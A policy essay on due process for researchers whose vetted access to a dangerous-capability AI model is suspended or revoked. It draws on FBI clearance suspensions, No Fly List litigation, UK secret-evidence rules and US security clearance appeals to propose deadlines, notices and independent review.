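The virologist should also be able to download their own files and past conversations. They have usually seen this material already, so an export adds little danger. If some of the model's answers look hazardous, the provider can release everything else and hold those answers back until a reviewer has checked them.

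A suspension should also stop the automatic deletion of logs. Otherwise, under a retention period like Anthropic's 30 days for Mythos, the conversations that would clear the virologist could be deleted while the provider was still investigating.

### How a suspension becomes a revocation nobody decided

Suspensions without a time limit can last more than a year, as they have at the FBI. When the FBI suspends an employee's security clearance, it normally also stops their pay and bars them from its buildings. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024) found that 106 employees had spent six months or longer suspended in the previous five years. On average, 527 days passed before the FBI restored or revoked the clearance, or the employee left. Department policy was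 to end suspensions as quickly as circumstances allowed, but it set no deadline.

Overlapping misconduct investigations, rather than neglect, caused some of the delay. But an employee who left while suspended in effect lost the clearance permanently, although nobody had decided to revoke it. The inspector general warned that managers could exploit this by suspending someone in the hope that they would resign. The DEA, part of the same department, pointed out that suspended employees kept their status as government employees. The inspector general replied that this status becomes untenable when an unpaid suspension is long and has no time limit.

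Under department policy, employees who believed that a suspension was retaliation for whistleblowing could not take that complaint to the inspector general until the FBI had made a final decision to revoke. Any delay by the FBI therefore delayed their remedy. A provider that allows appeals only against revocation would put a virologist in the same position, so the right to appeal should begin with the suspension.

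### Fourteen days or an open end

An expiry date matters most when somebody forgets a case. Suppose the provider suspends all 100 legitimate users whom the hypothetical detector wrongly flagged in a month. Reviewers clear 90 of them after an average of seven days. The other ten cases stall, perhaps because a reviewer changes jobs or a laboratory's reply goes to the wrong inbox.

If suspensions lapse on day 14 unless a manager renews them, the ten forgotten users each lose 14 days of access, whereas open-ended suspensions might last as long as those of the FBI's long-suspended employees.

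| | Lapses on day 14 | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| 90 users cleared after an average of 7 days | 630 days lost | 630 days lost |
| 10 forgotten users | 140 days lost | 5,270 days lost |
| Total | 770 days lost | 5,900 days lost |

Under the open-ended policy, the ten forgotten cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the harm. Faster reviews of the other 90 would barely reduce the total.

But reviewers may forget dangerous users too. If they do so equally often, about 1 in 23 of the forgotten users is dangerous, and that person regains access to the model when the suspension lapses. When *L*, the daily harm from a dangerous user, is more than about 22 times *C*, the daily harm to a legitimate one, the decision rule favours keeping all of them suspended. This is a serious objection to automatic expiry, because it applies in exactly the cases where the provider was right to suspend on weak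 evidence.

Restoring restricted access would meet much of the objection. If the restrictions remove 90% of the danger and legitimate users regain half of what they lost, letting the suspension lapse into restricted access is better than continuing it unless *L* is more than about 110 times *C*. For a few capabilities, such as help with making a virus more transmissible, even restricted access may be too dangerous. The provider could keep those blocked until someone decides the case, restore the rest on day 14, and escalate the missed deadline to a senior manager.

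A suspended laboratory can also cause delay by taking weeks to answer the provider's questions. The provider could reasonably pause the 14-day period while it waits, as long as it records the pause and sends a reminder. If the laboratory never replies, the provider may end the grant, but it should record the missing reply as the reason and not imply misconduct.

### Finding stalled cases in the records

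For each suspension, the provider should record when it began, the grounds, who ordered it, the next deadline and how it ended. A case with no new entry for two weeks has probably stalled. Renewals that repeat the previous reasons word for word suggest that nobody is investigating. The provider should also count suspensions that ended only because the researcher left or the grant expired, since these are the most likely to be disguised revocations.

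A provider should send its list of overdue suspensions to someone outside the team that orders them, who can ask for the list if it doesn't arrive. Justice Department policy required monthly reports on every clearance suspension that exceeded 90 days, but the FBI admitted that it had not been complying, apparently since the pandemic. The 527-day average emerged after employees complained and the inspector general asked for the data.

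## Notice, reasons and evidence that must stay secret

A suspension can end sooner if the researcher knows what to explain. Suppose a virologist logs in on Monday and finds the message "Your access has been suspended for a policy violation." The cause could be questions the virologist asked on Sunday, a colleague's paper attached to a chat, or a form the university forgot to update. The virologist might spend a day collecting biosafety certificates when the provider only wanted to know who was using the account.

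### A notice the virologist can answer

A usable notice needs only about 100 words:

> We suspended your vetted access at 09:00 on Monday 7 December. The suspension ends on 21 December unless a senior manager renews it. We have not found that you did anything wrong. Early on Sunday, someone used your login to send 20 questions about mutations that help a virus spread. Section 4 of the programme terms limits you to your approved project, which is vaccine design. We have attached the questions. Please tell us by 10 December who sent them and why. You can appeal until 6 January using the form below. You can still use your ordinary account and download your files.

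The laboratory can use the dates to decide whether to postpone an experiment. The virologist can use the rule and the questions to argue that the work belonged to the approved project, or can discover that a student sent the questions. The third sentence matters if a head of department sees the notice. The provider must also disclose any use of automation where Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies.

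The provider should send a copy of the notice to the person who oversees the programme at the university, because a thief who controls the virologist's login may also be reading their email. That copy can leave out the questions, which the employer may not need to see.

A notice also shouldn't combine different reasons. OpenAI's refusal message for its cyber programme gave the reason as either the user's identity or the account's eligibility. The security researcher in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* had passed the identity check and guessed that the real cause was an earlier, accidental application for the organisational version of the programme, but couldn't test this.

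### What full reasons could give away

Providers do have grounds for withholding some information. If a provider quotes the exact sentence that triggered a classifier, an attacker can reword it and try again from another account. Someone with 20 accounts could compare 20 notices and work out roughly what the classifier lets through. Giving reasons can also alert a suspect, who may then destroy laboratory notebooks or warn other people involved. And if a doctoral student in a laboratory of six people reported the virologist, almost any detail could identify the student.

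The detector is the easiest of these to protect. The virologist already knows what they typed, so a list of their questions reveals little about how it works. The provider can reveal even less by attaching the whole session instead of only the three questions that triggered the detector. It can also keep the detector's score and threshold secret, since the virologist doesn't need them to explain the research. An informant is harder to protect, because sometimes only one person could have known what the accusation describes.

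Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as the US government's No Fly List shows.

### The No Fly List before 2014

American courts have spent more than 15 years considering how much the government must tell people it bars from flying. The No Fly List is part of a larger terrorist watchlist maintained by an FBI-run centre. Officials can add someone on reasonable suspicion, a standard well below "more likely than not".

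Under the original procedure, a traveller whom an airline had turned away could complain to the Department of Homeland Security. The department reviewed the case and sent a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the traveller was on the list. If the traveller went to court, the government showed its evidence to the judges but not to the traveller.

Thirteen US citizens sued in 2010. One of them, the Marine Corps veteran Ayman Latif, had been unable to fly home from Egypt. He lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't attend the medical evaluations required to keep them.

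In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown of the federal district court in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and found the procedure for challenging a No Fly List placement unconstitutional. The government needed little evidence to list someone, and travellers had to guess what to rebut, so even a simple mistake could go uncorrected. Court review didn't solve this, because the judges saw the same one-sided file.

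Brown cited the case of a woman named Ibrahim, whom the government put on the list in 2004 through human error. It took her off soon afterwards, but nobody discovered the error until 2013. In the meantime, the government revoked her student visa and refused her a new one.

Brown allowed the government to keep its secrets from travellers. It could give them unclassified summaries, or show the classified reasons to lawyers with security clearance. She accepted that the government might sometimes have to withhold everything, but she required it to decide this case by case, and a court had to be able to review the decision.

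That October, after more than four years of litigation, the government disclosed that seven of the thirteen were not on the list, as Brown recorded in *Latif v. Lynch* (2016). About 98% of complaints to the department turn out to have no connection with anyone on the watchlist, according to a government document quoted in *Fahmi Moharam v. TSA* (Wilkins, 2025). Under the old policy, the people who made these complaints also received a letter that told them nothing about their status.

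### Summaries, and one sentence about Yemen

Under the revised procedure, the department first tells US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the list. If they ask for more, it sends a second letter naming the criterion they met, usually with an unclassified summary of the reasons. The traveller can reply with evidence. The screening centre then makes a recommendation, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides.

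The six plaintiffs still on the list received their letters in late November 2014 and had until 15 December to respond. In January the TSA decided to keep all six on it.

The summaries differed greatly. One man learned that he had allegedly told FBI agents about weapons training in Somalia. Another man's letter gave one sentence of reasons, citing concern about the "nature and purpose" of a trip he made to Yemen in 2010. He could describe the trip, but he did not know which part of it had caused concern.

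Judge Fisher's opinion in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) set a demanding test for such omissions. A listed traveller is normally entitled to all the reasons and to the unclassified evidence itself. The government may withhold a reason only if two conditions hold:

- The reason is classified and truly affects national security.
- No reasonable substitute, such as a summary or disclosure to a cleared lawyer, is possible without the same danger.

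A court should also make the government explain what it withheld and why no less restrictive measure would have been enough. But after reading the secret file, the judges accepted even the sentence about Yemen, because they found that fuller disclosure could have revealed highly sensitive information, such as the names of cooperating witnesses. The other plaintiffs lost too, partly because the court thought more disclosure wouldn't have helped them.

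Other judges have accepted reasons that gave very little detail. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a due process challenge by a woman named Busic. The TSA had told her that she "may be a threat to civil aviation or national security", which just repeats the wording of the statute.

### FBI v. Fikre and the cases since

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused and later sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that this ended the case.

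In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The government had promised not to relist Fikre on the "currently available information", but it could still relist him for repeating conduct it had never disclosed. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Alito wrote separately that the ruling should not be read as requiring the release of classified information.

A virologist whose access returns without explanation similarly cannot tell whether asking Sunday's questions again would lead to another suspension. The provider should therefore explain both why it suspended access and why it restored it.

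*Fikre* has not forced the government to say much more. Fahmi Moharam, a dual US and Yemeni citizen, couldn't board a flight home in October 2017. He asked for reasons the following March. Almost two years later, the government told him it had concerns about his "activities" in Yemen, which an interview at a US consulate had not resolved. The TSA refused to show his lawyer the evidence, even though the lawyer had a top-secret clearance.

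Six weeks after *Fikre*, the government took Moharam off the list and made him the same promise it had made Fikre. The D.C. Circuit dismissed his case as moot, partly because he had not asked for an injunction or a formal declaration of his rights. No court decided whether he had received enough information.

In *Long v. Bondi* (Rushing and Gregory, 2025), another appeals court did apply *Fikre* and revived the claims of Saadiq Long, a truck driver, after his removal from the list. Long had at least received reasons he could answer, including an arrest in a named Turkish city in November 2015.

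In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected another challenge, in *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*. *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on "no-fly" list* (2026), a critical account by the travel-rights site Papers, Please!, reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Khalid and his lawyers never saw. It adds that even the TSA head, who made the decision, did not receive some of the material behind the screening centre's recommendation. If so, the TSA head could not fully check the recommendation. An AI provider should avoid this by giving the whole file to whoever decides a case.

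These rulings are only a partial guide for AI providers. A virologist who loses AI access usually suffers less than someone who can't fly home to their family, so their claim to full reasons is weaker. In a 2004 case that *Latif* discusses, two foreign pilots lost their US licences on classified evidence, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision because their interest in flying abroad was small compared with the danger. But a provider usually has less to keep secret than an intelligence agency, since its main evidence is often what the researcher typed.

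### The gist rule and special advocates

British courts have been stricter where a person's liberty is at stake. From 2005 the government could impose control orders on terrorism suspects, which could confine them to their homes for much of the day. The government relied heavily on secret evidence for these orders. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, could read that evidence and argue for the suspect in a closed hearing. After reading it, the advocate needed permission to discuss the case with the suspect.

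In *AF (No 3)* (2009), nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a special advocate alone did not make the process fair. The suspect had to know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions, although the sources and details could stay secret. Lawyers call this minimum the gist. The government must disclose it however strong the secret evidence is, and if it won't, it may have to give up the order. The Home Secretary later revoked AF's order rather than disclose more.

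The judges were following a decision by the European Court of Human Rights from earlier that year, which Lord Hoffmann followed reluctantly because he thought it was wrong. The European case shows roughly how much detail is enough. Some detainees could answer the accusations because they knew the government accused them of meeting named suspects at particular times and places. Those who knew only that they supposedly belonged to extremist groups could not. Two more had seen evidence that they moved money, but not the evidence linking the money to terrorism, which they needed to dispute.

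By this measure, "20 questions about mutations that help a virus spread" would give the virologist the gist, while "concerns about your virology work" would not. If the secret evidence was decisive, the sentence about Yemen would probably have failed too.

The rule that a person must be told the gist of secret evidence against them does not apply in every case. Kashif Tariq, a UK immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation, and he claimed discrimination. His liberty was not at stake, and in 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal could hear secret evidence without giving him the gist, with a special advocate to protect his interests.

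The virologist's loss is closer to Tariq's than to AF's, but a provider would still do well to adopt the gist rule for revocation. Doing so usually has little downside, and the provider is unlikely to find its own mistakes without the researcher's answer.

### How much to tell the virologist

A provider can adapt the two conditions in *Kashem*. It should withhold a reason only if disclosure would cause a specific, describable harm and no summary or confidential check would avoid that harm. An employee who knows the facts should sign a record of what the provider withheld and why. These rules allow four levels of disclosure.

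| Level | What the virologist learns | Who else checks the evidence | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasons | The conduct, the rule and the flagged questions | Nobody, unless the virologist appeals | Normally |
| Summary | The allegation and rough dates, but not the source | An independent reviewer, who confirms that the summary is fair | An informant or another user could suffer |
| Security officer | The general subject, and that the provider has withheld evidence | The institution's security officer, in confidence | Somebody must check facts inside the laboratory without warning it |
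| Independent reviewer only | The same | A reviewer from outside the team that ordered the suspension | The officer may be involved, or the law forbids wider disclosure |

If a student reports that the virologist let visitors use the vetted login, the provider could write in its summary, "We have information that people outside your approved group used your access in November." The virologist can answer by listing everyone who had the password. The provider doesn't need to mention the student or the afternoon when the student saw it happen.

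A security officer can quickly find out whether the laboratory has a project that explains the questions. But the officer works for the university, which may prefer to sacrifice one researcher to keep its programme, so the officer shouldn't count as the virologist's representative.

An independent reviewer has the same weakness as a special advocate, because neither knows what the virologist would say. The reviewer should be able to question the virologist after reading the file, and to release more of it if the provider's reasons for secrecy are weak. The provider could check the wording of questions for accidental disclosures, but it shouldn't be able to stop the reviewer from asking about a subject.

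Secret reasons can justify a short suspension more easily than a revocation. If a provider can't tell the virologist even the gist of its reasons, it should usually block the dangerous topics and restore the rest of the access. This may leave a dangerous person with some access. If the reviewer agrees that even restricted access is too dangerous, the provider may have to end all access, but it should record that the virologist never had a chance to respond to the reasons.

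### When the reasons can wait

The virologist will discover a suspension at the next login, so there is little point in hiding it. The provider should immediately send a basic notice that gives the start and end dates, how to appeal and what still works, but it can give the reasons later.

Police have a stronger case for delaying notice than an AI provider does. US law lets a judge postpone notice of a search if immediate notice might endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or let a suspect flee. The first delay is ordinarily up to 30 days, and the judge can grant extensions, usually of up to 90 days each. Investigators who secretly search a house want the suspect to carry on as normal. A suspended virologist already knows that something is wrong, and can't erase the provider's logs. Delay can still protect notebooks and samples in the laboratory, or give the provider time to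 identify other people involved.

Without a deadline, delays can last more than a year. *Latif* describes how the US Treasury froze the assets of a charity called KindHearts in February 2006, telling it only that the investigation concerned links to Hamas. The Treasury did not send its unclassified evidence and a three-page summary of the classified evidence until May 2007. The charity replied with 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury mislaid. A federal court ruled that the notice was inadequate and the hearing too slow.

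For an AI provider, these limits would be workable:

- If a thief may be reading the virologist's messages, the reasons can wait until the provider has confirmed the virologist's identity another way, normally within 24 hours.
- If disclosure would endanger a person or evidence in the laboratory, a senior manager can delay the reasons for up to seven days and must record why.
- If police or another authority ask for a delay in writing, it can last up to 30 days. A longer delay needs a new request with up-to-date grounds.

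The virologist's time to reply or appeal should start only when the reasons arrive. The suspension should still lapse on day 14 unless a senior manager renews it, even if the virologist doesn't yet know the reasons.

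## Appeals on the security clearance model

After a researcher responds to the reasons for a suspension, someone has to judge the response. The US government has decades of experience making such judgments about security clearances, which give people access to classified information. A clearance resembles vetted access in that the government grants it after a background check, the holder's job may depend on it, and officials can withdraw it because of what the holder might do in future.

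The appeal procedure depends on who employs the clearance holder. Contractors have the strongest rights, largely because of a case brought by William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his job after the Defense Department revoked his clearance. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that neither the President nor Congress had authorised the department to do this without letting Greene confront the witnesses against him. President Eisenhower responded with an executive order that still governs contractors' cases. Civilian government employees and members of the armed forces are covered by a later order, which gives them weaker rights.

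### How a contractor contests a withdrawal

The rules for contractors are in the eCFR's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates clearance holders. If it can't conclude that a contractor's access is "clearly consistent with the national interest", the case goes to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA).

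The department may suspend the clearance in the meantime if it has a reasonable basis for concluding that continued access poses an imminent threat. Two senior officials must agree, and the rest of the case must then move faster. To lift the suspension early, they need information that "conclusively demonstrates" that the threat has gone, a much harder test than the one for imposing it.

The case then goes through these steps:

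1. **Statement of reasons.** The contractor receives a written list of allegations, as detailed as national security permits.
2. **Answer.** The contractor has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath, and must ask for a hearing in the same document. Anyone who misses the deadline can lose the clearance without one.
3. **Access to the file.** If neither side wants a hearing, the government's lawyer sends the contractor all the relevant material. The contractor has 30 days to respond, and an administrative judge decides on the papers.
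4. **Hearing.** If either side wants one, the contractor gets at least 15 days' notice. Both sides can call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's.
5. **Decision.** The judge makes written findings on the allegations. The rules require this "in a timely manner" but set no deadline.
6. **Appeal.** The losing side has 15 days from the decision to give notice of an appeal and 45 days from the decision to file its arguments. The other side then has 20 days to reply.

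Some cases end after the second step, because the government's lawyer can withdraw the statement of reasons if the answer shows that the allegations are unfounded.

The final step, an appeal at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), is a written argument that the judge got the case wrong, according to ClearanceJobs' *Majority of DOHA Appeals Still Result in Clearance Denial* (2021). The Appeal Board accepts no new evidence and looks only for harmful errors. A provider shouldn't copy the ban on new evidence, because a university might take weeks to confirm that a virologist's queries belonged to an approved project.

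A clearance case normally stops when the contractor no longer needs access, for instance after changing jobs. But if the department had suspended the clearance, the contractor can insist in writing that the case continue. This rule is also worth copying, because a virologist whose university drops them from an AI programme during a suspension would need the same right to get a decision.

### Civilian employees and the armed forces

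Civilian employees and members of the armed forces rely on section 5.2 of Executive Order 12968, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995). Someone who loses a clearance must receive:

- a written explanation, as detailed as national security and other laws permit;
- the documents behind the decision within 30 days of asking, as far as freedom-of-information and privacy law would release them;
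- notice that they may bring a lawyer or other representative, at their own expense;
- a reasonable opportunity to reply in writing and request a review;
- a written appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field;
- a chance to appear in person before an authority "other than the investigating entity".

These protections apply to denials and revocations, so a suspended employee has to wait for a decision before using them. An agency head can withhold any of them by personally certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security. Under the order, section 5.2 creates no procedural or substantive rights.

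In the Defense Department, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency sends the statement of reasons, considers the person's written reply and decides the case. According to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Personal Appearance Program*, the person can then appeal and appear before one of the office's judges, who sends a recommendation to an appeals board.

| | Contractor | Civilian employee | Member of the armed forces |
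|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | DOHA judge | DCSA | DCSA |
| Hearing | Before that decision | After it, on appeal | After it, on appeal |
| Judge's role | Decides | Recommends | Recommends |
| Final appeal | DOHA Appeal Board | The appeals board of the employee's part of the department | The appeals board of the member's part of the department |

An employee or soldier therefore speaks to a judge only after losing the clearance. The department tried to fix this. DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* describes changes DCSA made in April 2023 to let people appear by video before it reached a final decision. ClearanceJobs, in *New DCSA Due Process and Appeals Procedure* (2025), expected them to keep their DOHA hearing too, which would have given them two chances to speak.

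The reform ended in February 2026. In the *Legal Determination* (2026), Earl Matthews, General Counsel of the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), concluded that DCSA could not hold the hearings because it was the investigating agency. He also found that DCSA had not met requirements on the right to a lawyer, witness testimony and timely access to the evidence. He declared void every decision that DCSA had based on its own hearings and sent the cases to DOHA.

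In May, a Justice Department opinion reached the same conclusion and extended it to defence intelligence agencies that investigate their own staff. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) quotes the opinion's reasoning that a separate authority can take "a fresh view of the evidence".

An AI provider should adopt this separation before its first case, and can easily do so by keeping the employees who investigated the virologist off the appeal. DCSA's mistake hurt even people who had won, because DOHA must now check their cases for errors that may have impaired national security and can order a new hearing.

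DOHA is only partly independent. The General Counsel appoints its judges, who are department lawyers, and must ensure that they have the independence to decide fairly. A separate reviewer inside an AI company would also be only partly independent, but this is better than having the investigators review their own work.

### The adjudicative guidelines and the whole person

Contractors, employees and service members all face the same standards, in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. It has 13 guidelines, lettered A to M:

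- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference (A to C);
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and finances (D to F);
- alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct (G to J);
- handling protected information, outside activities and use of information technology (K to M).

Each guideline lists conduct that could disqualify someone from holding a clearance, along with mitigating conditions that could allow them to keep it. The adjudicator then applies the "whole-person concept", weighing all the reliable information about the person, good and bad. The adjudicator considers nine factors: the seriousness of the conduct, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age and maturity, whether they acted voluntarily, any rehabilitation, their motive, their exposure to pressure, and the chance of a repeat.

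If the concern is about a current clearance holder, the adjudicator also considers whether that person reported the problem voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and has changed their behaviour. This gives people a reason to come forward. If a university expects to lose its whole AI programme over a shared password, it may hide the incident.

The mitigating conditions for handling protected information and using information technology transfer well to AI access.

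| Mitigating condition | How it might apply to a virologist |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent, someone reported it promptly, and there is no sign of harm or a pattern | A student used the virologist's login by mistake, and the laboratory told the provider the next morning |
| Training was inadequate or instructions were unclear | The terms didn't explain whether an attached paper counts as part of a request |
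| The person responded well to counselling or retraining | After a warning, the laboratory gave everyone separate logins |
| The conduct was long ago or infrequent and is unlikely to recur | The virologist asked one question outside the approved project two years earlier |

A provider should borrow the format of the clearance guidelines but write its own grounds for withdrawing access. It has little reason to investigate a virologist's drinking or debts, which matter for clearances because they can impair judgement or expose someone to pressure. The provider's list could cover a false application, work outside the approved purpose, attempts to evade safeguards, sharing access and failing to protect login details. A list limits discretion only if its terms are specific. The clearance guidelines let officials act on a pattern of "questionable judgment", a term broad enough to cover most kinds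 of conduct.

The directive also forbids adverse action based on an examiner's technical reading of a polygraph without other significant information. A provider could adopt nearly the same rule for revocations by never relying on a classifier's score alone and requiring a reviewer to identify supporting evidence in the requests or the researcher's conduct.

Adjudicators have options between full clearance and none. They can recommend letting someone continue with a warning, or grant a conditional clearance with extra monitoring or restricted access. For the virologist, the equivalent is restricted access to the model.

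### Time, cost and outcomes

*DOHA Hearings*, a July 2026 guide by Jones on a website for jobs that need clearances, describes the case of a software engineer at a defence contractor. DCSA issued her statement of reasons on 9 May 2025. She answered, asked for a hearing and testified by video. The judge ruled against her 266 days later, on 30 January 2026. A government shutdown that sent every DOHA judge home accounted for 43 of those days.

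This is only one case, and DOHA publishes no average. But the formal steps alone could take 100 days if both sides used all the time available to them: 20 for the contractor's answer, 15 for notice of the hearing, 45 for the appeal arguments and 20 for the reply. That total assumes that DOHA schedules the hearing the day the answer arrives and that the judge rules at the hearing. A provider that gives itself 14 days to decide on a suspension can't use this timetable, and doesn't need to, since most disputes about a virologist's queries involve a few pages of logs and one research project.

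Figures on outcomes are old or incomplete. ClearanceJobs estimated in an undated article that DOHA received 35,000 to 40,000 cases a year, cleared about 96% and sent a statement of reasons in the remaining 4%, which would be 1,400 to 1,600 statements a year. The article refers to an office that the department has since replaced, so these numbers don't describe the current caseload. According to the headline of ClearanceJobs' 2021 article, most DOHA appeals still ended in denial.

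DOHA publishes individual decisions with identifying details removed, but not its reversal rate. Jones points out that cases DOHA closes before they reach the hearing office produce no written decision, so the published decisions omit some of the contractors' easiest wins. An AI provider could publish short summaries of its decisions to show researchers which explanations succeed. In a programme with few laboratories, it would have to remove more than the names, because colleagues might recognise a virologist from the research topic.

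Contractors pay for their own lawyers, while the government always has one at a hearing. A contractor who wins can claim lost earnings only with clear and convincing evidence that the department's gross negligence caused the loss, and can never recover legal fees. The judge cannot compel witnesses to appear, so a supervisor who might support the contractor can decline.

These costs would deter many scientists from appealing the loss of a software tool. A provider can keep the process inexpensive by having the reviewer ask the questions, with no company lawyer arguing the other side. It can still let the virologist bring a lawyer or, as the clearance rules allow, a representative who isn't one. In a dispute about viral mutations, another virologist may be more useful than a lawyer.

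### Why courts rarely review the merits

A person who loses every internal appeal has little chance in court. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility because the Navy had denied him a clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision to deny the clearance.

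The Court gave two main reasons. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and granting one means predicting whether a person might compromise secrets, which the Court thought only people with expertise in protecting classified information should do. It added that clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

Egan had received notice and a chance to respond, and the Court assumed that the board could still check whether the Navy had followed its procedures. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, from a Stanford Law Review symposium, argues that the case was narrower than people often think. Later courts have nevertheless extended its reasoning to many other claims. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in April against a former Homeland Security employee who alleged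 that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints about disability discrimination.

The D.C. Circuit distinguishes between the merits of a clearance decision and the method used to reach it. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an FBI intelligence officer lost his clearance after a polygraph and his refusal to answer questions about disclosures to the media. A review committee upheld the revocation, partly because of its duty to resolve all doubts in favour of national security, and the FBI fired him. The court refused to review his constitutional claims because they challenged the reasons for the revocation. In an earlier case, it had agreed to consider whether questions asked in the clearance process violated employees' constitutional rights, because that dispute was about method.

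An AI provider could similarly argue that outsiders shouldn't review the merits, since judges know little about virology. But this is a reason to appoint an outside reviewer who understands virology, rather than to have none.

### The 2025 revocations and Mark Zaid

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a group of named people without the usual procedure. The group included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment. Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades and needed it to advise clients on classified matters.

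Zaid sued in May, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the government from applying the order to Zaid (*Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025). The government admitted that it had given Zaid none of the usual process, but argued that *Egan* barred the courts from reviewing the decision. Ali disagreed because no agency had assessed whether Zaid was a security risk, so there was no expert judgement for a court to second-guess.

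Ali found that Zaid was likely to succeed on his claims that the government had punished him for protected speech, violated due process and interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer. Losing a clearance is not normally enough to support a due process claim, but Zaid had shown that the revocation damaged his career and that officials had publicly attacked his character. Trump had called him a "sleazeball", and a press release accused those losing their clearances of having "abused public trust".

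The court restored Zaid's clearance without deciding whether he deserved one. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*, reported that the government would comply with the ruling while it appealed, but that agencies might revoke the clearance again for new reasons.

The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 14 May 2026. Law&Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation* describes how Judge Neomi Rao pressed Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, on what would happen if a president cancelled the executive orders that set out the procedure and then made an individual decision. Lowell replied that the Constitution would still limit how the president made that decision. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that, in a hearing the same day on similar orders against law firms, a government lawyer told the judges that courts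 could not review a revocation even if the president's reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

The court does not appear to have ruled yet in Zaid's appeal. In August, Newsday's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) reported that Frank Kendall also planned to sue over his clearance.

Zaid's case shows why a procedure needs to bind senior leaders. Suppose the virologist publicly criticises a provider's safety record, and the following week an executive orders staff to withdraw the laboratory's access. If the appeal reviewer can ask only whether staff carried out the order correctly, the appeal is useless. The reviewer should be able to require the provider to cite one of the listed grounds and give evidence for it, and to restore access if the provider can't.

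Providers can also do better than the executive order, which gives people no rights they can enforce. If a provider writes its appeal procedure into its contract with the university, the university could ask a court to enforce it. The provider might still want an emergency exception. The contractor rules have one, but only a department head can use it, after determining that the normal procedure is incompatible with national security.

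### Who should bear the doubt

The clearance system puts most of the risk of error on the holder. In a contractor's hearing, the government must support disputed allegations with "substantial evidence", which the judge in the software engineer's case defined as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". The contractor must then explain or rebut the allegations, and has the final burden of persuading the judge. The guidelines require the judge to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

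The best argument for this presumption is that a leaked secret can't be taken back, while a person without a clearance can usually find other work. The government is also predicting behavior, and if it had to prove that someone would betray secrets, it might have to wait until they did. Finally, the clearance holder often has the best information. An employee with unexplained wealth knows where the money came from, just as a virologist knows why they asked about a mutation. All three arguments apply to dangerous biology too.

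The presumption also has serious drawbacks. When most suspects are innocent, most of the people who can't remove every doubt are innocent too. In the earlier example, about 14 flagged users remained under suspicion after a human review, and about 4 of them were dangerous. If doubt counted against them, all 14 would lose their access, about 10 wrongly. The presumption also weakens the appeal, because a reviewer who is unsure can uphold the decision without finding out more.

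As under the decision rule, doubt can justify a short suspension but not a revocation for misconduct. Giving all 14 users restricted access instead would leave about four dangerous people with some access, so the provider would have to keep the most dangerous capabilities blocked and monitor all 14 closely.

A provider can still expect the virologist to explain the flagged requests, and may draw conclusions from a refusal or a false answer. But once the virologist gives a plausible explanation that fits the approved project, the provider should have to show why it is probably wrong.

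## Appeals on the select agent model

A second US system for withdrawing access covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. They include the Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and ricin. This system is closer to a virologist's daily work than security clearances are. Congress tightened control over select agents in 2002, after the anthrax letters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) share responsibility for the system.

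A laboratory must register before it may keep a select agent, and everyone who could gain access to one needs personal approval. A researcher who loses access therefore has their own approval to defend, unlike a virologist who uses OpenAI's biology programme through a university. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people.

### Fixed bars and broader suspicions

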